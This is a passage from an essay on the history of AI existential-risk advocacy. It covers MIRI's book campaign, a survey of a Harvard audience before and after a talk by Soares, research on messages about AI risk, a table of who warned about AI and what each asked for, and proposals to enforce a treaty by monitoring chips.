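At the end of 2025 MIRI told potential donors that it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. It reported encouraging signs, such as members of Congress saying the book had influenced their thinking and strangers seeming more aware of the issue. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million that year, about 13 times the Singularity Institute's 2009 budget. It had about seven people working on communications and wanted to hire someone to measure which arguments worked.

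*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports one such measurement, a survey of the audience at a talk Soares gave about the book at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments Kestin had collected in advance, before the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies went on largely unimpeded.

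The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median could only jump from the middle of one to the middle of the next. Of the 89 people, 29 gave a higher answer afterwards, 6 gave a lower one and 54 gave the same one.

People new to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Experts may have already heard the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that AI experts who read one of four assigned articles became very slightly more concerned on average, but the change was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

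The Harvard audience was far from typical. Its members had chosen to hear a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate before it began was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in a similar 2023 survey. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who had also co-written the survey, and nobody asked the audience again a month later to see whether their answers had changed.

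People who believe in the danger may still not act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and to children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Possible reasons include that people don't want to think about death and that they see no connection between the risk and their own lives. Hibbard had looked for such a connection in 2005, when he tried to bring superintelligence into the debate about pensions.

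MIRI's new campaign clearly grew out of the old one, since Yudkowsky is central to both, but it is less clear that the old one prepared the public. In July 2023, two years before the book, 70% of American voters in one poll agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. By then ChatGPT had been available for more than six months, and the poll question repeated a CAIS statement whose signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Most of those voters had probably never heard of the Singularity Institute. The early advocates may have influenced some of the signatories, but the release of ChatGPT, which anyone could talk to, is a simpler explanation of why the public listened.

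### Who gives the warning, and what they ask for

The speakers and their requests have changed a good deal since 2000.

| Year | Who gave the warning | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Joy | Give up the research |
| 2004 | Singularity Institute | Stop relying on the Three Laws and support work on Friendly AI |
| 2005 | Hibbard | Regulate the machines' goals |
| 2014 | Hawking and three other scientists | Take the danger seriously and study it |
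| 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Pause the training of AI systems for six months |
| 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares | Stop the race to superintelligence by international agreement |
| 2026 | AI employees | Pace the development of the most advanced AI |

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared in July 2026. Employees of AI companies can see what their employers are building, which gives them an advantage over nearly everyone who gave the warning before 2015. Their warning is also unlikely to be an advertisement for their work, because it might slow that work down.

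Their employers' statements are harder to interpret. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that leaders of the field now say the singularity has arrived, meaning the point at which machines begin to speed up their own development. Hassabis has said that people are "standing in the foothills of the singularity". The Singularity Institute had dropped "singularity" from its name in 2013. An executive who uses the word may be giving a sincere warning, but he is also telling investors that his product will transform the world.

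Yudkowsky's policy position has changed the most. In 2001 he opposed both relinquishment and regulation. He and Soares now want governments to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence. This is close to what Joy wanted, though Joy would also have restricted genetic engineering and nanotechnology.

Joy never explained how inspectors could enforce a ban on knowledge. MIRI's governance staff are studying whether governments could monitor the chips used to develop advanced AI. Unlike ideas, chips are physical objects that inspectors can find and count, so a treaty could be enforceable for as long as building a superintelligence requires a very large number of chips.
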